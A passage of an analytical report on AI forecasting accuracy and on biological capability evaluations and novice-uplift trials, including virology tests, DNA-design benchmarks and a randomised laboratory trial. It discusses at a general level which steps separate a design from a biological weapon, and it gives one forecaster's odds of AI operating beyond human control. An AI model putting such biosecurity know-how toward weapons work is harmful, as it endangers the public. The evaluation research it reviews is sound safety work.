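The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because the combined median came within a point of the actual result by mixing forecasts that were much too low with others that were somewhat too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that o3's reported score of about 24% was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overreacted, and their median was about 10 points too high.

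Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The range contained the answer for 70% of these respondents on Cybench, which is mild overconfidence, and for 87% on SWE-bench Verified. So the Cybench miss was large, but most of these respondents' ranges included the result.

Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggested two reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend and only remarked that the test seemed hard. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores. A company might do this because a high score on a hacking test suggests that its model is good at cyberattacks, which invites scrutiny.

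That second argument was sensible, though it turned out to be wrong. A benchmark question resolves on published scores, so the answer depends partly on what companies choose to publish. A forecaster could predict the models' ability perfectly and still lose points by underestimating what companies would publish. A low forecast on Cybench therefore doesn't necessarily show that the forecaster expected weak models.

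### Scoring the risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigned to its own models. These came from the company's 2023 framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%. All three levels rose, so the Brier scores are:

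- Cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49
- Autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12

The mean is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

This comparison is too fragile to show that the panel was no better than a coin. The panel would have beaten the coin if its median on the weapons question had been 32% instead of 30%. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40% but never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category when it reorganised its framework in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the level unchanged, the panel's mean would have been 0.23, which is better than the coin's. If the level had risen, the mean would have been 0.28, which is worse.

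The three questions that resolved were also closely linked. They covered one company's models over one year, and the company assigned the levels. A model that is much better at using a computer may well be better at both hacking and working alone, and a company that becomes more cautious may raise several levels at once.

Suppose the three levels had been so closely linked that either all would rise or none would. The panel would then have been predicting a single event, and its best answer would have been the same probability for all three questions. It gave 60%, 30% and 65%, which average 52%, so it would have had almost no opinion on whether the levels would rise. Giving different odds to the same event would also have worsened its score whatever happened. If nothing had risen, it would have scored 0.29, again worse than the coin. Real levels are not that closely linked, but three of them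 still provide far less evidence than three unrelated questions would.

The forecast about weapons deserves more attention than the average because it missed by the most and concerned the worst harm. OpenAI's "high" level required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningfully better help to people with basic training. Many respondents doubted that models would manage anything truly novel, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that models would help non-experts much, which Epoch AI counts as a mistake because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the standard.

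That judgement is too strong, because OpenAI first applied its "high" label in biology as a precaution. The respondents were wrong about what OpenAI would do, so the 0.49 is fair, but they may still have been right about how much the models help.

Respondents thought OpenAI had reason to play down increases in risk, which may also have lowered this forecast. But Epoch AI points out that this belief should have lowered the other risk forecasts by as much, and the medians for cybersecurity and autonomy were twice as high. Doubt about biology in particular therefore explains more of the miss.

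### Forecasters who expected too much

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the AI Digest survey and made nearly the opposite mistake. She recorded her predictions on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She later found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 had made its sudden jump. She thinks her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels were fine.

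Her revenue forecast was far too low. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach about $17 billion in annualised revenue, and AI Digest's figure was about $30.5 billion. The median respondent forecast $16 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error. AI Digest had told respondents that revenue was about $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, though, gives only $19.2 billion.

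Cotra's record is a good reason not to conclude from the 2022 result that forecasters always underestimate AI. Other forecasters who expected fast progress also had mixed results. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast. One did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

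Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests that someone might expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level machines to take a long time, because they think the benchmarks measure little of what matters.

### Forecasts for 2026

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's report on *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The panel uses "expert" broadly, since the largest group, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks and another 60 were economists.

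Progress has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, as the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic given that the set of questions had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment under that post. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and 14% would have been about two.

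The panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question more closely connected with dangerous capabilities. It used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given chance of success. The question was how long the best 80% time horizon on software tasks would be by the end of 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and these were the medians:

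- Experts: 3.4 hours
- Superforecasters: 3.5 hours
- Public: 3 hours

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's median forecast was already too low, and the experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record, with more than seven months to go.

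The same experts gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds by 2028. Cotra puts the long-run pace at a little under two doublings a year for the easier standard of 50% success. If the 80% horizon grows at that pace from the May result, it will pass 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours early in 2027. One unusually strong model can make a trend look steeper than it is, so the experts may prove less wrong than this suggests, though that would take a sharp slowdown.

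Other questions on the panel depend on opinion instead of measurement. For example, panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence will exist by estimating when most of the panel will agree that it does. That gives a clear resolution rule for a vague event, but the answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report after critics pointed out that it had confused predictions about what panellists would say with predictions about the world.

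AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second one-year survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, and its questions come due at the end of the year.

Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. She predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of December, a little above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative", because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. Her 2025 benchmark forecasts had been too optimistic, so adjusting her 2026 forecasts to correct for that error would have moved them in the wrong direction.

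Cotra's new forecast may never resolve. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that her colleagues can write new tasks quickly enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

She also gave probabilities for much more extreme events by the end of 2026:

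- 10% for nearly full automation of AI research
- 2.5% for AI systems that could survive and multiply indefinitely if all humans died
- 0.5% for an AI population that operates outside human control and that even the US military could not stop

If none of these happens, Cotra's Brier scores will be 0.01, 0.0006 and 0.00003. Those are excellent scores, but a sceptic who answered 0.1% to all three would do only slightly better, and no panel could distinguish the two forecasters using one year's results. The 10% forecast is also hard to resolve because she defines it by an experiment that no company is likely to run. AI research would count as automated if progress slowed by less than a quarter after the leading AI company fired all its technical staff.

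## Tests of biological knowledge, laboratory advice and design

The virology test that surprised the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is one of many that companies, governments and independent testers now run on new models. Most of these tests measure one of four things:

- Knowledge: the model answers difficult questions about biology or chemistry.
- Troubleshooting: the model reads about an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and has to work out why.
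- Planning: the model writes instructions for an experiment, and graders check whether anything essential is missing.
- Design: the model uses databases and scientific software to design DNA or proteins on a computer.

Testers usually compare models' results with those of people who have doctorates in the subject. This makes it fairly easy to date when models caught up with experts on written tests, but it is harder to tell from the results what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

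### Overtaking the virologists

SecureBio runs the Virology Capabilities Test, which it developed with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, even with internet access, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

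| Model | Date | Score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Not given | More than half |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not given | All |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Not given |

In about two years, models went from beating the median virologist to beating every virologist who took the test. They had passed the median more than a year before SecureBio published the comparison, which helps explain why so many forecasters thought matching top virologists was still years away.

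The scoring may make the difference between models and experts look larger than it is. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is marked right only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Suppose every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. The virologist would get all five right on 22% of the questions (0.74⁵), while a model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. So o3's score, twice the experts' average, could come from an advantage of 11 percentage points on each statement. Strict marking is still reasonable for laboratory advice, because one wrong detail can ruin an experiment.

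The latest score, 61%, comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers several versions of the model. The version that got this score had its biological classifiers switched off, and SecureBio excluded any questions the model refused. The score therefore measures what the model can do, and the public version would give less help.

Excluding refusals can also distort comparisons. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on molecular biology, only Claude Opus 4, which had refused more than half the questions, had a higher score. If Opus 4 mostly refused the hardest questions, its score on the rest overstates its ability.

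A model might also score well by exploiting clues in how the answers are written. SecureBio made a second version of the virology test that is harder to pass this way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too, so the kinds of clues SecureBio removed explain little of its score.

### The UK government's series

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. It published its main results in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. AISI's biology and chemistry question sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, which it keeps private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

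In 2022 the best models scored about 23% on biology, 40% lower than the PhD holders' 38%. They overtook the PhD holders at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the PhD holders. Their score rose by roughly 13 percentage points a year.

So the gap on these questions closed within about two years, and models then pulled ahead at much the same speed. On SecureBio's test, models also overtook the typical expert in early 2024. The two organisations wrote their questions separately and recruited different experts, so the agreement is good evidence that the date does not depend on one odd test.

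Other skills followed over the next 18 months:

| Skill | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | First model above PhD holders | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from text | First model above experts | Mid-2024 |
| Writing experimental plans | First feasible plans | Late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images | First model above experts | Mid-2025 |

By late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting from text, and the best scored almost 90% higher. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so the best model would have scored about 83%.

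This result depends on the test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% on ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, where the expert baseline was 54%. A forecaster using ProtocolQA would have said in early 2026 that the gap was still open, although it had been closed on AISI's questions since mid-2024.

AISI used AI graders to score each written plan out of 10, with a score below 5 meaning that the plan lacked something essential. It then had some of the plans carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores. This is better evidence than a score alone, but "feasible" only means that a competent person could make the plan work. The person who most needs a model to write the plan may not be competent.

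### Designing on a computer

Models were slower to become good at design, which involves many steps that have to fit together. AISI tested whether models could design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. By 2025 the models could find the necessary pieces in online databases without being told which ones to look for. But they struggled to complete a whole design, and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. Even so, AISI estimated that AI could help cut the work from weeks to days.

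It is unclear whether models still had this weakness in October 2026. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) repeated the finding that month but cited AISI's report from the previous December. AISI does not seem to have published a newer plasmid result, so the finding is about models that were at least a year old by then.

Newer tests suggest that the weakness has shrunk. SecureBio's ABC-Bench gives AI agents three tasks that combine biology with software, including designing DNA fragments that fit together and writing code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design in every run. A real robot running code written by an older OpenAI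 model also assembled DNA correctly in three experiments.

However, ABC-Bench tests each task separately, so a perfect score on one step doesn't show that a model can do the whole sequence. The models in AISI's test failed when they had to join the steps together. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology on ABC-Bench but sometimes lost marks by submitting code with the wrong indentation. Such mistakes are easy to fix, but a long task gives a model many chances to make one.

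### Specialised biological tools

Besides chatbots, scientists use specialised AI tools for biological design that learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. Some predict a protein's shape, and others generate new proteins or whole genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence on both chatbots and these specialised tools. It cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

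The specialised tools have produced the more striking designs. Researchers used one family of models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. But later research found that the working designs were close to known natural sequences. Chan and colleagues found no published experiment confirming that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked.

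Reviewers disagree somewhat about how fast the tools are improving. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, calls progress during spring 2026 "steady, incremental". Chan and colleagues put more weight on the combination of better tools, AI agents and automated laboratories, and conclude that turning a design into a physical result is getting easier. Both could be right, since small improvements in separate tools can add up to a large one when an agent can use them all.

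General models are also making specialised tools easier to obtain. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited descriptions. The agents were given training data but no internet access. They rebuilt some tools well but had little success with a highly complex one. There was moderate evidence that they had memorised parts of the tools during their own training, so the results may overstate how well they would do with a tool they had never seen. In later tests by SecureBio, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards outperformed the published tools in some cases.

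This matters because some developers withhold parts of a tool to prevent misuse, which gives less protection if an agent can reconstruct those parts from a scientific paper. Many developers withhold nothing, and 61.5% of the tools that one survey classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports researchers' complaint that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

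### Between a design and a weapon

To turn a computer design into a weapon, someone would have to obtain the materials, make it, and test whether it does what the software predicted. They would then need to produce enough of it, keep it working, and release it in a way that harms people, all without being caught or hurting themselves.

Chan and colleagues treat the steps toward a dangerous organism as separate achievements. Predicting what a protein does is much easier than designing one that works, which is easier than making a living organism. Most organisms that work are harmless. A design can also be new to science without being dangerous, so novelty is a poor measure of risk.

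Making the DNA is an especially useful stage at which to intervene, because most people have to order it from a company, which can check both the order and the customer. A test of design ability includes neither that check nor the months of failed experiments that usually come between a promising design and a working one.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested part of that work using 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. AI agents were given the evidence available at the time and asked what experiment should come next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments and often had the knowledge they needed, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out, but their main weakness was choosing what to do with that knowledge.

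That result is weaker than it looks, because the criteria came from what each laboratory decided, when another choice might have been just as good, and because there were only 20 tasks. But it suggests that a model can beat experts at answering questions and still be a mediocre guide to a research project, where someone first has to work out what to ask.

### What a high score leaves out

None of these tests measures whether a person has the manual skill for laboratory work, can buy the right materials, or could produce something in quantity. They also cannot measure intent. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. In two cases, the users were researchers seeking help with work that makes dangerous viruses more potent, which can have a legitimate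 purpose. Anthropic found it difficult to tell what such users intended, even with access to their conversations.

High scores on these tests could also overstate how much a model knows. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may have seen similar questions in training, or that its developer may have trained it to do well on a particular benchmark.

Saturation is also a growing problem. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". A score of 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test leaves plenty of room to improve, so that test is not saturated in the ordinary sense. But once models began to outperform every virologist who had taken it, human scores could no longer serve as a benchmark for further progress. SecureBio can still measure that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points more than GPT-5.5, but it can't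 use human scores to interpret the difference.

Scores on different tests also no longer rise together. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than earlier models on virology and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of very rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model's biological abilities showed no distinct step change. Scores on knowledge tests would level off once models knew most of what the questions cover, even if the models were still improving at biology, so these results are not evidence that progress has stopped.

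Testers have responded by building tests from unpublished results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. A model cannot have memorised these answers, but 21 experiments are too few to measure small improvements. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that published papers tend to leave out.

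### The dispute over unwritten know-how

Much of what a good laboratory scientist knows is tacit knowledge, which is not in any textbook. Researchers disagree about how much the lack of it hinders amateurs who want to make biological weapons.

Those who think it is a strong barrier point out that people learn laboratory work by doing it, usually for years and beside someone more experienced. A novice may follow every written step and still fail, without knowing which step went wrong, so they think better answers from a chatbot help only a little. The laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI had no significant effect on whether novices completed the work, seems to support this view. Chan and colleagues roughly agree, concluding that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial obstacle.

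The opposing view is that AI is making this know-how available to anyone. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that few people have been able to work with dangerous viruses because the training takes so long, and that models could now turn amateurs into serious threats. The Virology Capabilities Test supports this argument because SecureBio wrote it to cover tacit knowledge, including things virologists recognise by sight, and models still beat the experts. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that calls the barrier overstated and shows a current model accurately guiding a user through a demanding virology procedure.

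Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit" for two different things. Some know-how, such as what a failing cell culture looks like, is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down. A model can learn that and pass it on. Other know-how, such as handling delicate samples without contaminating them, is physical, and reading about it is a poor substitute for practice. A written test can only cover know-how that can be put into a question, so even a perfect score would not measure physical skill.

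The best new evidence on why the novices in the trial failed comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, done for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It found that the models, which dated from mid-2025, frequently gave incorrect advice, so lack of know-how was not the only thing holding the novices back. A 2026 model gave correct recommendations where an older one had been wrong.

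This can be reconciled with the test results. Models of that period were already outscoring most virologists, but o3's score of 43.8% means it failed to give a fully correct answer to more than half the questions, and novices are the users least able to spot the errors.

The finding weakens the case for a strong barrier but doesn't refute it. If bad advice caused most of the failures, novices should do much better with the models of late 2026. If clumsy technique caused them, better models will help only a little until robots can do the handling, and amateurs are unlikely to have such robots. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis shows that the advice was often wrong, but it cannot show how many novices would have succeeded with correct advice.

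## Controlled trials with novices

Testing a model on its own can show that it answers questions better than a virologist, but not whether a person does better with the model than they would have with a search engine.

A randomised controlled trial can test whether AI helps novices with a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, let one use AI and the internet and the other only the internet, and give both the same task. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might be keener or more skilled, and so do better even without it. Random assignment tends to even out these differences, and it lets researchers calculate how large a gap between the groups luck alone could produce.

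In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference. They also recommend testing the model by itself to find out whether the person using it adds anything.

### Studies of written work

The first studies compared what people could write, which is cheaper and safer to test than laboratory work. Chan and colleagues summarise two from 2024. OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating biological threats and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which participants play the attackers, and found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with a model and plans made without one.

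Both studies used models from before 2024, the year models first outscored the typical expert on written tests. Half of the participants in OpenAI's study had doctorates in biology, so it was only partly a study of novices.

AISI later got a very different result. In its study, mentioned earlier, AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

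Odds are successes divided by failures, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the AI group's rate would be about 34%. If 40% had, it would be about 76%.

A study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio found an effect of similar size. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy was only about 3.4 times as high.

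This result comes from fewer people than it appears to. Ten of the novices answered all the written question sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. The other 47 worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using AI.

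AI gave no advantage on one long virology design task, where the internet group scored slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's help elsewhere came from finding information, which matters less when people have weeks to look for it themselves.

### The Active Site trial

Written answers still don't test laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift" for gains in practical ability, and describes a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) say that earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports a much larger trial by the research non-profit Active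 Site.

That trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

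Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but almost no instructions. They had to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to ask for. The staff who assessed their results did not know which group each participant was in.

Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together used harmless materials to model the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main measure of success. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

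The table compares the results with the success rates the researchers had assumed, based on pilot work, when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | Assumed: internet only | Assumed: with AI | Result: internet only | Result: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
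| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers were about right on growing cells without AI but far too optimistic about the other two tasks. They had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, the one core task where the AI group did worse.

Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often complete beginners would succeed at such work. Nine people finished every task, including five beginners who did so in eight weeks with only the internet. They did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, so the share who could do the whole project alone is presumably much lower.

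### What the trial could have missed

So few people succeeded that one or two could have changed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help slightly.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The researchers had planned for 90% power, based on an expected 14 or so successes in the internet group and 31 in the AI group. The internet group had only five, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the trial's test. That is a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet group's.

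Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance was about 73%.

The confidence interval supports the same conclusion. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have greatly reduced the success rate or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

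However, the trial rules out the largest effects. If AI had improved the odds of finishing as much as it improved the odds of writing a feasible plan in AISI's study, about a quarter of the AI group (19 people) would have succeeded. The trial would very probably have detected an effect that large.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety researchers should decide in advance the smallest effect that would be worrying and test whether the data rule it out, rather than stop at "no significant difference". Their example is a fivefold improvement, which the Active Site result comfortably excludes. The result cannot exclude a doubling, so anyone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous learns little from it.

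They also want such studies to have 95% power. Detecting a doubling of the odds from Active Site's baseline would then take roughly 550 people in each group, about seven times as many as took part in its study.

### Smaller signs of help

The AI group did better on most of the other measures. It led on four of the five tasks, including the two outside the core. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where luck alone would produce a gap that big about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

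Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference between the groups in success at growing cells was statistically significant (80% against 62.5%). Leaving out people who quit can bias a randomized comparison, since AI might affect who gives up, but the two groups lost almost the same number (13 and 12). A bigger problem is that the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and each extra comparison raises the chance that at least one result is significant by luck.

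The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps within the tasks, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Someone who reaches a late step has usually passed all the earlier ones, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. But they suggest that AI helped more people start the tasks and get further through them.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. AI in mid-2025 most likely raised novices' success rate somewhat, and probably less than threefold.

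### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. These were their median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

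The AI group's result was too far below these forecasts to be put down to bad luck. If the group's true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters thought, 77 people would produce four or fewer successes in only about one in 280 trials. If the rate had been 27%, that would happen in about one in a million.

The forecasts look more accurate as ratios. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. The virologists' percentages were the least accurate, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. They mainly overestimated how well beginners would do. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn, though 17 virologists are too few to be sure that they differ from the other forecasters.

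The trial clearly shows that forecasters overestimated how many novices would finish with AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about AI's relative effect.

The institute's earlier biology panel, which was a different group, had made the opposite mistake by underestimating models on the virology test.

The overestimate of the trial's results may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite a study of forecasts for 100 social science projects, which found that forecasters tend to overestimate how much an intervention will achieve. The trial's forecasters also knew that models were beating virologists, and may have assumed that novices would get most of the benefit.

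After seeing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half the answers for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. In an AI group of 77 people, only exactly five successes would fall in that range. Such close agreement is surprising because only four people in the first trial's AI group succeeded and the models in a repeat would be a year newer.

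### Why AI did not help more

The novices' lack of hands-on skill, a common explanation for the result, accounts well for the low success rates in both groups, but not for why the groups didn't differ. Suppose that AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and that only one person in ten has the skill to carry a plan out. Then 2% succeed without AI and 8% with it. Both rates are low, but AI makes success four times as likely, and the trial rules out an effect that large. So AI can't have improved people's plans nearly that much, unless a lack of hands-on skill held back the AI group more than the other.

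The results for separate tasks also count against the explanation. Growing cells is delicate physical work that people usually learn from a colleague, yet more than half the internet group managed it, and AI seems to have helped most with this task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, which starts with a problem that someone can solve entirely on a computer.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The results for growing cells fit that view, but the results for producing a virus fit it less well, since more than four-fifths of both groups failed.

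Wrong advice explains more. Rodriguez and colleagues also reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people who had requested the right materials, so nearly all the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt. Of these, 29 also chose a method that could work, and 12 succeeded.

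That is a success rate of 41% for people who started the physical work with a sound plan. If all 60 people who requested materials had done as well, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, since the people who found the right answer despite bad advice were probably more capable than the others. Hands-on skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed or ran out of time.

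The novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models had recently become better than experts at diagnosing problems from images. Zhang and colleagues' novices seem to have had similar trouble, since they often scored below the models they were using. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

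If poor use were the main problem, people who used AI more might be expected to do better. In the Active Site trial, heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, but AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Both findings are weak evidence because participants chose how much to use AI. A diligent person may ask more questions, but so may someone who is stuck. A proper test would randomly assign some participants to receive much better training.

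Finally, the models tested are now out of date. Models from 2026 give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they also handle badly written questions much better. Both changes should help novices in particular, and they are the best reason to think the revised forecast of 7% is too low.

### Repeating the trial

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a snapshot and commits the organisation to repeating the study. No repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The trial closest in size was in cybersecurity rather than biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes this randomised trial, which the UK institute commissioned to study how AI access affects attackers below expert level. In it, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between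 September 2025 and January 2026.

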